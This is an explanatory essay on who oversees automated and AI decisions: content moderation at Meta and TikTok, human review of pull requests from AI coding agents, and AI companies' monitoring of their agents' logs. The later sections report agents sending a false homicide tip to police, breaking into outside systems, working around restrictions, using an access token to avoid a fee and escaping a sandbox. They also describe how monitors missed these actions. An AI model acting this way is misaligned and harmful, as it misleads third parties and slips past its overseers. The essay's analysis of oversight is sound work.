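Several platforms have been moving more of this work from people to AI, and companies are also automating checks on their own products. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its internal risk assessments, in which staff had examined new features for possible harm to users before release.

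In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported that Meta would cut back on outside contractors, such as Accenture, whose employees review posts by hand. Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May. According to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by APC, a network of digital rights groups, these included staff on the teams that deal with disinformation, hate speech and harassment.

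Then in June the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the plans, reported on Meta's shift from human to AI review. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), large language models had taken over about half of the requests for human review that year, and the cut in human review could exceed 90% for some types of content. The shift could save Meta billions of dollars a year.

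Other outlets made this sound more sweeping. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) mentions in its text, but not its headline, that the figure applies to specific content formats. Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents a share of the work as a share of the staff. The two can differ a lot, because the posts left for people are likely to take longer to review.

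TikTok has made similar cuts. TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* reported that the company would dismiss hundreds of moderators from its trust and safety teams as it moved to AI. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported that by August 2026 layoffs at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain had affected hundreds of workers, and that the platforms were also relocating part of the work. Some of the lost jobs may therefore have gone to people elsewhere. In November, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported that dismissed TikTok workers were still fighting back.

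Besides deciding individual cases, moderators at Meta chose the images for the bank that caught the Colombian cartoon. If a language model took over that job too, it could add an image by mistake, and Meta could remove thousands of posts before any person had reviewed the image. A person might still notice the error on appeal, since Meta has usually sent appeals to human reviewers, but the appeal would then be the first human review.

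### The case for automation

The platforms have good reasons for using software. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says people posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in three months, and Meta removed less than 1% of them. If the total were 200 billion, removing even 0.5% would mean a billion removals. Speed also matters, because a scam advert can do most of its damage in the hours before a moderator reaches it.

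Meta (2026) sets out the company's argument in most detail. It reports that in early tests its newer AI systems:

- found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught
- caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes
- reduced user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%

Meta's AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the company previously covered about 80 languages. Without AI, threats in a language that no moderator reads may not be moderated at all. AI can also take over repetitive viewing of graphic material, sparing people who would otherwise watch it all day.

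Meta says it will deploy these systems only once they consistently outperform its current methods, and that people will keep making the riskiest decisions, such as those on reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts. But the company chose which early results to publish and gave few baselines. A 60% cut in mistakes could mean that the error rate fell from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%. Meta also expects AI to apply human judgement more consistently. That helps when the judgement is right, but the bank in the Colombian case consistently applied a wrong one.

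Under the DSA, large platforms must also publish error data for their automated systems. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures for the second half of 2025. Accuracy is the share of the software's judgements that were right. Precision is the share of the posts it flagged that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts it flagged.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
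|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is a nearly useless measure of moderation software when violations are rare. If one post in 100 breaks the rules, software that never flags anything is 99% accurate. YouTube reported nearly 99% accuracy for software that, by its own figures, missed almost every violation. The reported recall, the share of violations caught, is so low that YouTube may have calculated it differently from the other platforms.

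High precision can still mean a lot of mistakes. TikTok sent the database about 169 million statements in those six months. If 91% were fully automated and 2.4% of those were wrong, TikTok's software made about 3.7 million mistakes, or 20,000 a day. This estimate is rough because the 2.4% may not apply evenly to everything TikTok restricts.

Facebook's recall of 52% implies that the software missed nearly half of the posts that broke the rules, though users or moderators may have caught some of them.

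All these figures come from the platforms, and each platform has to decide what counts as a mistake. A company that counted only successful appeals as mistakes would record a wrongful removal as correct if nobody challenged it. To estimate recall, somebody has to check a sample of the posts that the software left alone. Outsiders also can't easily tell which users the errors affect. The rules require figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram supplied them all. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead.

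### What complaints miss

The DSA allows platforms to make the first moderation decision entirely by machine. Under Article 20, users then have at least six months to challenge a restriction free of charge, and people who reported content as illegal can complain if the platform leaves it up. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This requirement is separate from the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight.

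This requires somebody to be involved, though the wording leaves room for argument about how closely. "Supervision" might mean that a qualified person reads each complaint. A platform might prefer that software draft the decisions and an employee approve them in bulk, which would put that employee in much the same position as the insurance clerk with 400 letters.

Even on a strict reading, the article applies only when somebody complains. Suppose an image is in a matching bank by mistake, the platform removes 10,000 posts that match it, and 2% of the users appeal. Even if reviewers get every appeal right, they restore 200 posts and 9,800 stay down. Some of the users who don't appeal will not know that they can, and others will decide that the post isn't worth the trouble.

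The few users who persist often have a valid complaint. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies that settle disputes under the DSA, reviewed platforms' decisions to remove content under their rules on restricted goods, which would include the collector's sword. It reports that it disagreed with 65% of those decisions in its cases from April 2025 to March 2026. This is not an error rate for all such removals, since people are more likely to pursue a dispute when they think they are right. In the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, the platforms were unable or unwilling to hand over the content, so the Centre's reviewers could not examine it.

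Harmful posts that stay up are even harder to correct this way. The platform notifies people when it removes their posts, but the target of a fake video may never learn that it exists. In June 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, from Instagram. MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026) reports the Board's view that people who are not public figures often have to report sexualised deepfakes of themselves.

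Even repeated reports may not get content removed. In a 2025 case, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a gambling advert with a deepfake of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário. The Verge Today's *The Oversight Board says Meta has an AI deepfake problem* notes that the advert drew more than 50 reports and 600,000 views, and that the Board said Meta's reviewers weren't "empowered" to enforce the rule against such scams. More reviewers without that authority would not have solved the problem.

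In another case, in 2026, the Board upheld Meta's decision to disable an Instagram account used to threaten a woman journalist, but criticised how long the threats had stayed up. According to SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, the journalist had to use contacts inside Meta to get the posts reviewed, despite the company's automated moderation and its system for user reports. Someone at Meta could evidently review the posts, but those systems did not get the posts to that person.

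The Oversight Board chooses unusual and important cases, so they can't show how often any of this happens. Meta's internal audits of its human reviewers and automated systems might show it. In a decision about an antisemitic post that Meta had left up, the Board repeated an earlier request that the company publish those audits.

In the case of the threatened journalist, the Board also called on Meta to disclose automation's role in its account decisions and to prioritise human review in edge cases, according to Particle News. With disclosure, users would at least know whether a person had reviewed the decision. Sending edge cases to people is sensible too, but the software has to flag them as uncertain first. The Colombian cartoon was an exact match, so the software would not have flagged it.

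## Who reviews code written by AI agents?

Software teams usually aim to have a colleague read each change before it becomes part of the product, whereas on a social media platform a person may look at an automated decision only after somebody complains. Many software changes now come from AI coding agents, which can take a written request, edit the files and submit the result on their own. A colleague can still read the change first, but it is often hard to tell afterwards whether anybody did.

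### How a change reaches users

Suppose a ferry company's app starts showing every sailing an hour early when the clocks go forward in March. A developer asks an agent to fix it, and the agent adds an hour to every time in the timetable. The app is right until October, when the clocks go back and passengers start missing the last boat.

Before any of that happens, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect and discuss. A reviewer can comment on it, ask for changes or approve it, and an approval records that person's acceptance. Somebody then merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the shared code. Deployment puts the new version on passengers' phones. A colleague who read the code would have a good chance of noticing the extra hour.

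A project can require human approval at several of these points, but it generally has to opt in. On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, administrators can block a merge until somebody approves it, require approval from the affected files' owners, cancel old approvals when new code arrives, or name the people who must approve a deployment. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation of four coding agents with the terms that govern their use. They infer that all these settings are off by default, because GitHub explains how to turn them on without stating a default. Some administrators can also bypass them.

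GitHub is stricter with its own agent, Copilot, which cannot approve or merge its own pull request. The developer who gave Copilot the task can merge the fix alone unless the project requires approvals. In that case, the developer's approval doesn't count, so the ferry company would need a second person to approve it.

By default, someone with permission to change the code must click a button before GitHub runs automated checks on Copilot's work. GitHub advises reading the code first, but the checks run whether or not the person has read it. GitHub also offers an "agent merge" feature, in which a user tells a Copilot session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the project's rules allow. A person still starts the merge, but may do so before the final version of the code exists.

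### How many agent-written changes people review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. The requests came from AIDev, a 2025 dataset from other researchers, and from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these requests, 20,621 (61.4%) had no recorded review, and another 7,625 had comments only from AI. A person visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

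The figure covers only code written by agents and doesn't show how the same projects treat code written by people. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared the two within repositories (the stores that hold a project's code) that had both. The percentages below are shares of all pull requests in each group, calculated from the study's counts.

| Recorded review | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
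|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| **Any person** | **30.1%** | **30.8%** |

In these repositories, people took part about equally often whether a person or an agent had written the code. Most of the gap between 15.9% and 30.1% therefore comes from the other repositories, where people visibly took part in only about 10% of the 23,980 agent-written requests. This means the 84.1% reflects where agents were working as well as how people treated their requests. Some of the other repositories may be one-person projects with nobody to discuss a change with, but Duma and colleagues did not control for project size, the size of a change or a team's habits.

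The comparison still shows that review by people alone was almost three times as common for human-written requests as for agents' requests. Of the comments people made on agents' requests, 26% were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written requests. Someone who tells an agent to try again may have read its code carefully or only noticed a failed test.

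Some of the remaining comments aren't reviews either. Duma and colleagues sorted comments with text-matching rules, and the category they call "human review" includes "thanks" and "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". They had tried to separate such remarks from substantive feedback, but their annotators disagreed too often about which was which.

A missing comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code. The ferry developer could read the agent's fix, set a test phone's clock to October, find the error, have the agent correct it and merge the result without commenting on the pull request. Duma and colleagues would count that as no review. They count an approval without a comment the same way, because they can't tell from their data whether someone read the code silently or didn't read it. A study by Peralta and colleagues, which Farrag and Saber summarise, started from agent-written pull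 requests that people had reviewed. In the sample they inspected by hand, 33.1% of the rejected requests still had no visible reason for the decision.

Duma and colleagues also did not separate merged requests from rejected or abandoned ones. Nobody needs to review code that is never merged, so a rate for merged requests alone would be more useful.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares the review of agent-written and human-written pull requests over time. The study sampled 3,000 GitHub repositories that had both kinds and retrieved 2,860 of them. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the roughly 14% for human-written ones. The median time to merge agent-written pull requests rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to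 two or three hours in early 2026, while for human-written ones it rose from about five hours to eight.

This is a large improvement, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to current practice in such projects. However, the sample doesn't cover private company code, and the 12% depends on a generous definition of human review, which includes cases where the only person in the discussion was the one who submitted the request.

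### Whether the person who asked for the code counts

When a developer reviews code they asked an agent to write, only one person has seen it, rather than the two who see code written by one developer and reviewed by another. Agarwal and colleagues show how much this matters by averaging across projects over the whole period, including the early months when most agents' work went unreviewed.

| People in the discussion of a merged request | Agent-written | Human-written |
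|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the agent's user | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether the data show that agents have increased independent review or roughly halved it depends on whether the agent counts as the author or as a tool. If the agent is the author, the developer who gave it the task is an independent reader, and 65.5% of agents' requests had an independent reader, compared with 48% of human-written requests. If the agent is only a tool, the developer is checking their own work, and the share for agents' requests drops to about 25%.

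Both readings are partly right. The ferry developer didn't write the fix and may notice the added hour, as a colleague would. But a developer who thinks the clocks change only once a year will accept code based on the same misunderstanding. GitHub takes the stricter view and doesn't count the approval of the developer who asked for the code. Still, someone who reads the code closely and can stop it has reviewed it, even if they asked for it, so often only the second opinion is lost.

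A second opinion on code was useful, but it was never a thorough inspection. Farrag and Saber cite research on three open-source projects in which components had more defects after release if few people had taken part in reviewing them. In another study they cite, only 14% of 570 review comments at Microsoft were about defects, about half the number that suggested improvements to the code.

### What developers read

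*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how 17 developers said they check agents' work. One read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was content to let an agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was working, and put more effort into agreeing a plan beforehand and checking the result at the end.

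Developers often did that final check without reading the code in full. Some examined the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the result for anything odd, or asked two agents the same question and felt safer when they agreed. Many relied on tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. One developer said that if people could guarantee the tests, nobody would need to look at the code.

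Tests are better evidence than a plan, since they run the code. But if the ferry agent tests its fix only on dates in April, every test will pass. The developer who was ready to stop reading code anticipated this, and insisted that people review the tests and take full responsibility for them. Projects seem to do the opposite. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among projects that merge some requests without review, agents' changes to tests went unreviewed 69% of the time, compared with 25% for their bug fixes. Projects may be saving their attention for riskier changes, but reviewers can mistake a risky change for a safe one if its tests are bad.

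Agents' code was also harder to check because the developers hadn't written it. One developer struggled to change even a font size. Each time an agent corrected a mistake, developers felt they had to reread everything in case it had altered something else. Another developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". This developer had the time to read the code and the authority to reject it, but may not have known enough to recognise a mistake.

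Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same technology company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when participants mostly gave agents small tasks, so the findings describe the habits of early, heavy users. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) dates a jump in agents' reliability to November 2025.

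Their own survey, from August and September 2026, suggests that developers now treat reviewing a change and deciding to release it as separate jobs. Among 171 users of coding agents, 86% said that a person should mainly or entirely make the final judgement that a change is ready to ship. Only 36% gave the job of reviewing it for gaps, risks and problems mainly or entirely to a person, while 36% gave it mainly or entirely to the agent and 28% to both about equally. Nearly everyone agreed that developers must be accountable for an agent's mistakes.

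Those answers are compatible if the developer examines the agent's findings, and enough of the code behind them, before deciding. Otherwise the developer remains accountable and can still approve the code, but leaves the work that would inform that decision to the agent. The survey can't show which happens more often, because respondents said who should do each task, and they were not a representative sample (63% were in Germany).

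Ververs and colleagues also studied what four prominent developers had published about their use of agents, mostly before that jump in reliability. All four held themselves fully accountable for the results, but they disagreed about what this required. Simon Willison thought he had to deliver code proven to work, and Mitchell Hashimoto wanted a human to make the final judgement before release. Peter Steinberger oversaw the overall design and checked selected parts, which leaves more code unread. Armin Ronacher held that ownership could not pass to an agent, no matter who had written the code.

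Reviewers say they are tougher on AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, who answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Of the respondents, 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving AI's work. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written request and 19.4% would block a human-written one. Unclear ownership was a reason for 29.3% to pause over AI-written code, twice the share for human-written code.

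This seems inconsistent with how quickly agents' pull requests get merged. People may be describing how they would like to review code rather than how they do. The speed could also have an innocent explanation, since a developer waiting for an agent can read its work immediately, while a colleague's request may sit in a queue until the next morning.

### What the vendors' terms require

Developers' belief that they are accountable matches much of what they have agreed to in providers' terms. Farrag and Saber collected 121 documents, some of them duplicates, including product documentation for Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code and 18 policy documents from seven providers. The terms generally make the user, rather than the provider, responsible for the consequences of using the output. GitHub's terms for individuals require them to review, test and validate output before using it. Farrag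 and Saber found no such express duty in the three documents they searched that cover GitHub's volume-licence customers, typically larger organisations, although general law may still impose one.

Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions and for "bearing all risks" of using them. But Cursor's documentation also describes an agent that can do this evaluation. A team sets its approval criteria and a maximum level of risk, and the agent rates each pull request and can approve those below the limit. The agent doesn't approve a pull request if another AI reviewer has reported findings that need human review, and Cursor says the product doesn't replace a full code review. On the usual reading of such a contract, the team remains responsible for evaluating the code even if it gives the task to Cursor's agent.

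GitHub followed on 1 September 2026, announcing that administrators could let Copilot's code review feature approve changes. The option is off by default, and Farrag and Saber infer that Cursor's is too. A project that requires one approval might therefore merge one agent's code with only another agent's approval. The person who set the risk limit helped decide which kinds of change need a human reviewer, but has not reviewed the merged change itself.

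Farrag and Saber's main finding is that none of the documents they collected describes a record showing that the user did the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that somebody submitted a review, but not whether it was an approval or only a comment, and keeps the entry for 180 days. If the ferry company merged its fix at the end of March, the entry would be gone by the time the clocks went back. The pull request page would normally still show who approved the fix, but it can't show whether the approver read or understood the code.

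A claim that something is absent is easy to get wrong. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Farrag and Saber report that they had eight such claims checked by readers who had not made them, and five were false. For instance, they had reported that Claude Code's documentation described nothing that would stop a merge. A reader then found that in "auto mode" the agent by default blocks the merging of a pull request that no human has approved, until a person steps in. Another page showed that Devin asks for explicit approval before each deployment through its own hosting feature. The other three claims held up, one with a significant qualification.

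The claim about missing records was not among the eight, although the extra readers went through the same vendor pages. Farrag and Saber suggest weighing it against that rate of three in eight. It is somewhat more likely to be true than that, because software can easily log a click but has no straightforward way to record whether a reviewer understood the code. The study also covers only what vendors publish, so it would miss a review checklist that a company keeps for itself.

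### Rules in open-source projects

AI creates a particular problem for open-source projects because anyone can submit code to them. A stranger can now produce a long pull request in minutes and leave a volunteer to work out whether it is any good. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on how projects have responded. Among the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, 118 had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Some projects refuse AI-generated code entirely, while others accept it if the contributor understands it, has checked it and will help to maintain it.

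These rules make the contributor responsible, which is sensible because the contributor is the one who knows how the code was produced. But the rules alone don't assign anyone in the project to check that the contributor has done the work. The newspapers' bans on AI had the same weakness, though somebody normally has to merge a pull request.

A project can also ask contributors to show their work. Reviewers who answered the survey were willing to spend time on AI-written code if the request was limited in scope, explained why the project needed the change, and came with evidence beyond passing the automated checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. Without these, the reviewer has to do work that the contributor skipped.

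Stricter intake makes it harder for newcomers to get their code merged. One study that Rahman and colleagues cite found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would have been without the pressure from AI-generated contributions. Some of the requests that went unmerged as a result were presumably junk, but others may have come from people who would have stayed and become reviewers.

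### The Amazon outage

Rules about pull requests help only with changes that go through one. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. According to its sources, engineers had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a live system, and the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment. The sources said the engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval but had not needed it in this case.

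Amazon disputed the explanation. It blamed user error, not AI error, because an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the event was extremely limited and affected a single service in part of mainland China.

The disagreement over what to blame matters less for review than it might seem because, on either account, the agent had the engineer's permissions, which were too broad. An engineer working by hand could have deleted the same environment, but would have known they were about to do it.

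Amazon said that it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Peer review would help whether the next mistake comes from an agent or an engineer, but how much it helps depends on what the reviewer sees. A colleague who approves only the engineer's access, before the agent has decided what to do with it, gets no chance to object to a deletion.

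## Who reads the records of what AI companies' own agents do?

Amazon's new safeguard requires a second person to approve an engineer's access to a live system. AI companies run agents in tests and for their own work, and these agents take far more actions than anyone could approve one by one. The companies instead record these actions and search the records later, so catching a mistake depends on who has the job of searching them.

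### From a log to a person

An agent's log, also called a transcript, shows its instructions, what it wrote and what it did, such as which web pages it opened. Suppose an AI company tests an agent on a real hotel's website, and at 2 a.m. on a Sunday the agent books 30 rooms instead of one. An automated monitor, software that scans logs for signs of trouble, flags the run within a minute and posts an alert in a channel that three engineers share. On Monday each engineer assumes that whoever started the test has dealt with it, so nobody cancels the extra rooms and the hotel turns guests away all week.

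The hotel loses the bookings even though the log is complete and the monitor's alert is correct, because no engineer has the duty to read the alert and cancel the rooms. Much the same happened with Meta's alert about the Colombian cartoon.

Some systems act before anyone reads the alert. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built one in 2026 and describes it in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing its testing environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly getting internet access. If so, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This works even if the human is asleep, but only for the kinds of behaviour the classifier can recognise, and anything else stays in the log until somebody searches for it.

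### The Philadelphia police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about an unsolved killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the department collects tips about open cases.

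Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's account of its instructions to the model, which barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. In its tip to the police, the model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page gave no description of the killer. The model also asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields empty.

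From that night, Anthropic had a copy of the tip in its test logs, and the department had one in the website's tip records, marked as spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) adds that the notification email also went to spam. Neither organisation knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

The spam filter did more than any reviewer to limit the harm, because it kept the tip from reaching investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". That describes the outcome fairly, but Anthropic had no control over the filter.

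The police found no sign that anyone had breached their systems. In a statement carried by Fortune, they said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. They also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The delay was closer to three months. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip and nine days after it was discovered. A note on Anthropic's report, which Bot Mutiny quotes, gives the date as 8 October and says the company shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. The two dates may refer to a first call and a fuller briefing. Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide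 Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives after learning of the tip.

Taking a few days to work out what happened is reasonable, but Anthropic could have warned the police on the first day that one tip was false and explained the rest later. Still, the nine days were a small part of the delay, which also included 72 days when Anthropic had the evidence but did not know it.

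### Why nobody noticed for ten weeks

Neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune reports who, if anyone, was responsible for reading this run's log, so it is unclear which of the four ways of losing a reviewer applies. Anthropic may never have assigned the job, a team may have shared it, or the person assigned may have had too many other logs to read.

Anthropic's published accounts of its monitoring suggest another part of the explanation, that its systems were designed to detect different problems. The classifier checks for models that break out of a test or get online unexpectedly. In Philadelphia the model was supposed to be online, and it used a public form in the ordinary way. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over logs from recent internal evaluations, but these covered models it had not yet released, and Haiku 4.5 was already on sale.

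A monitor that compared the model's actions with its instructions might not have helped either. The instructions banned destructive actions, and software could easily have classed a short, polite message in a web form as harmless. A person who read the message alongside the page it answered would probably have seen the problem in seconds, because the model could not have witnessed anything.

Anthropic searched its logs on a much larger scale that summer, after finding that Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The scan had missed some relevant transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering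 files to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

That fourth log had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Staff found it because the company had to give the files to an outsider, which is a reason to let someone outside the company request them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need more than 70 years of full-time work. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

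The company published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the police tip. The result is consistent with the later discovery, since Anthropic considers the actions it disclosed in October much less severe than the break-ins. If the Philadelphia log was among the 481 million, the search could have covered it and correctly reported no further break-in. A clean result from a search like this is evidence only about the problem the company searched for, so somebody still has to decide what else to look for.

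### What Anthropic changed

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form. The department processed none of them. In another case, a model used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee.

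Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. For the police tip, however, Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that Claude appears to have been producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. Claude's motive matters for retraining it, but the tip would have misled a detective who read it either way.

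The company made several changes:

- It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.
- It built tools that blocked every one of the disclosed cases when it tested them.
- It moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them.
- It began moving internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment.
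- It is modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely.

Cutting off internet access is the most dependable of these measures, because an agent that can't reach a police website can't send it a false tip, even if no one reads the logs. But it is meant to be temporary. The new blocking tools are harder to judge, because Anthropic tested them on cases it already knew about, and the next problem may be as different from a false tip as the tip was from a break-in. Central management could make it easier to give one team responsibility for all the logs, but the company would still have to assign that duty.

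Anthropic will also have to decide when its monitoring is good enough to restore internet access. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification. The US government has so far focused on what happens after a company finds a problem. Stan reports that, after Anthropic briefed the White House, officials said AI firms must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. Such a rule might have shortened the nine days, but companies would still have to read their logs to find the incidents recorded there.

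### Who can stop an agent

Searching old logs comes too late if an agent is still doing damage, so somebody has to be able to stop it. Fortune reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in AI models. Stan notes that OpenAI also disclosed that an agent had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

If a company built a switch that cut off any agent within a minute of an order, it could interrupt an agent that spends hours working its way into a network, but it would be too slow to stop an agent from submitting a web form.

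The minute it takes to stop an agent begins when somebody gives the order. If a monitor flags a run at three in the morning and the only person allowed to stop it reads the alert at eight, the agent keeps running for five hours and a minute. To avoid that delay, somebody has to be on duty, know that the alert is theirs to handle, and be allowed to stop an expensive job without first getting a manager's approval.

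### The Tumbler Ridge account

In a 2025 case, software flagged a customer's conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI employees read them and disagreed about whether to tell anyone outside the company. The case didn't involve an agent's actions, but the steps were the same.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 over messages describing gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and contacted the police only after the shooting.

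OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral. It said the account's activity had not met its threshold, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It said it kept the threshold high because reporting people too readily can invade their privacy and distress young people and their families when police turn up unannounced.

These are serious reasons. Someone who describes a shooting to a chatbot may be planning one, writing a story or having a crisis that a police visit would make worse. The public knows about this account because of what happened eight months later, and one terrible case can't show how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If OpenAI reported every such account, the police might have trouble finding the few that mattered. No one can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

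OpenAI considered the messages serious enough to ban the user, which it could do on its own authority, but they did not meet its threshold for telling anyone else, including the police. OpenAI later said that the shooter had opened a second account, which it discovered only after the police released the shooter's name.

The employees who discussed the account had read the messages and formed a view, as a reviewer of a flag is supposed to do. A duty to escalate would also require reviewers to pass a case to somebody who can act on it, and a company has to specify when that duty applies, who makes the decision and how quickly. At OpenAI the worried employees did pass the case upwards, and by the Journal's account the decision then belonged to the leaders. Under the company's threshold, the leaders had to report the account only if they judged the danger to be both credible and imminent. Imminence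 is hard to judge from a chat log, since a person can be dangerous for months without mentioning a date.

After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that under its revised criteria it would refer the same account to the police. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The company also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police. This will save time once somebody decides to refer an account, but it would not have settled the disagreement in June 2025, when the employees who wanted to call the police needed their leaders to agree.

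## Why do people check less when the duty is shared?

About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, and some urged calling the police. In the hotel example, by contrast, three engineers saw the same alert and each left it to somebody else. Any of them might well have cancelled the extra rooms if the alert had come to them alone. Psychologists have studied this kind of inaction since the 1960s, first in emergencies and later in routine checking.

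### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched from their homes while a man killed Kitty Genovese, and that none had called the police during the attack. The newspaper later acknowledged that the article had greatly exaggerated the number of witnesses and how much they understood. By then the article had inspired a famous experiment, whose results don't depend on the article's accuracy.

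Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a small room and said the student would discuss the problems of college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were all recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and, in the next turn, began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went silent after about two minutes. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not ask what anyone else was doing. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure, and stopped the experiment after six minutes.

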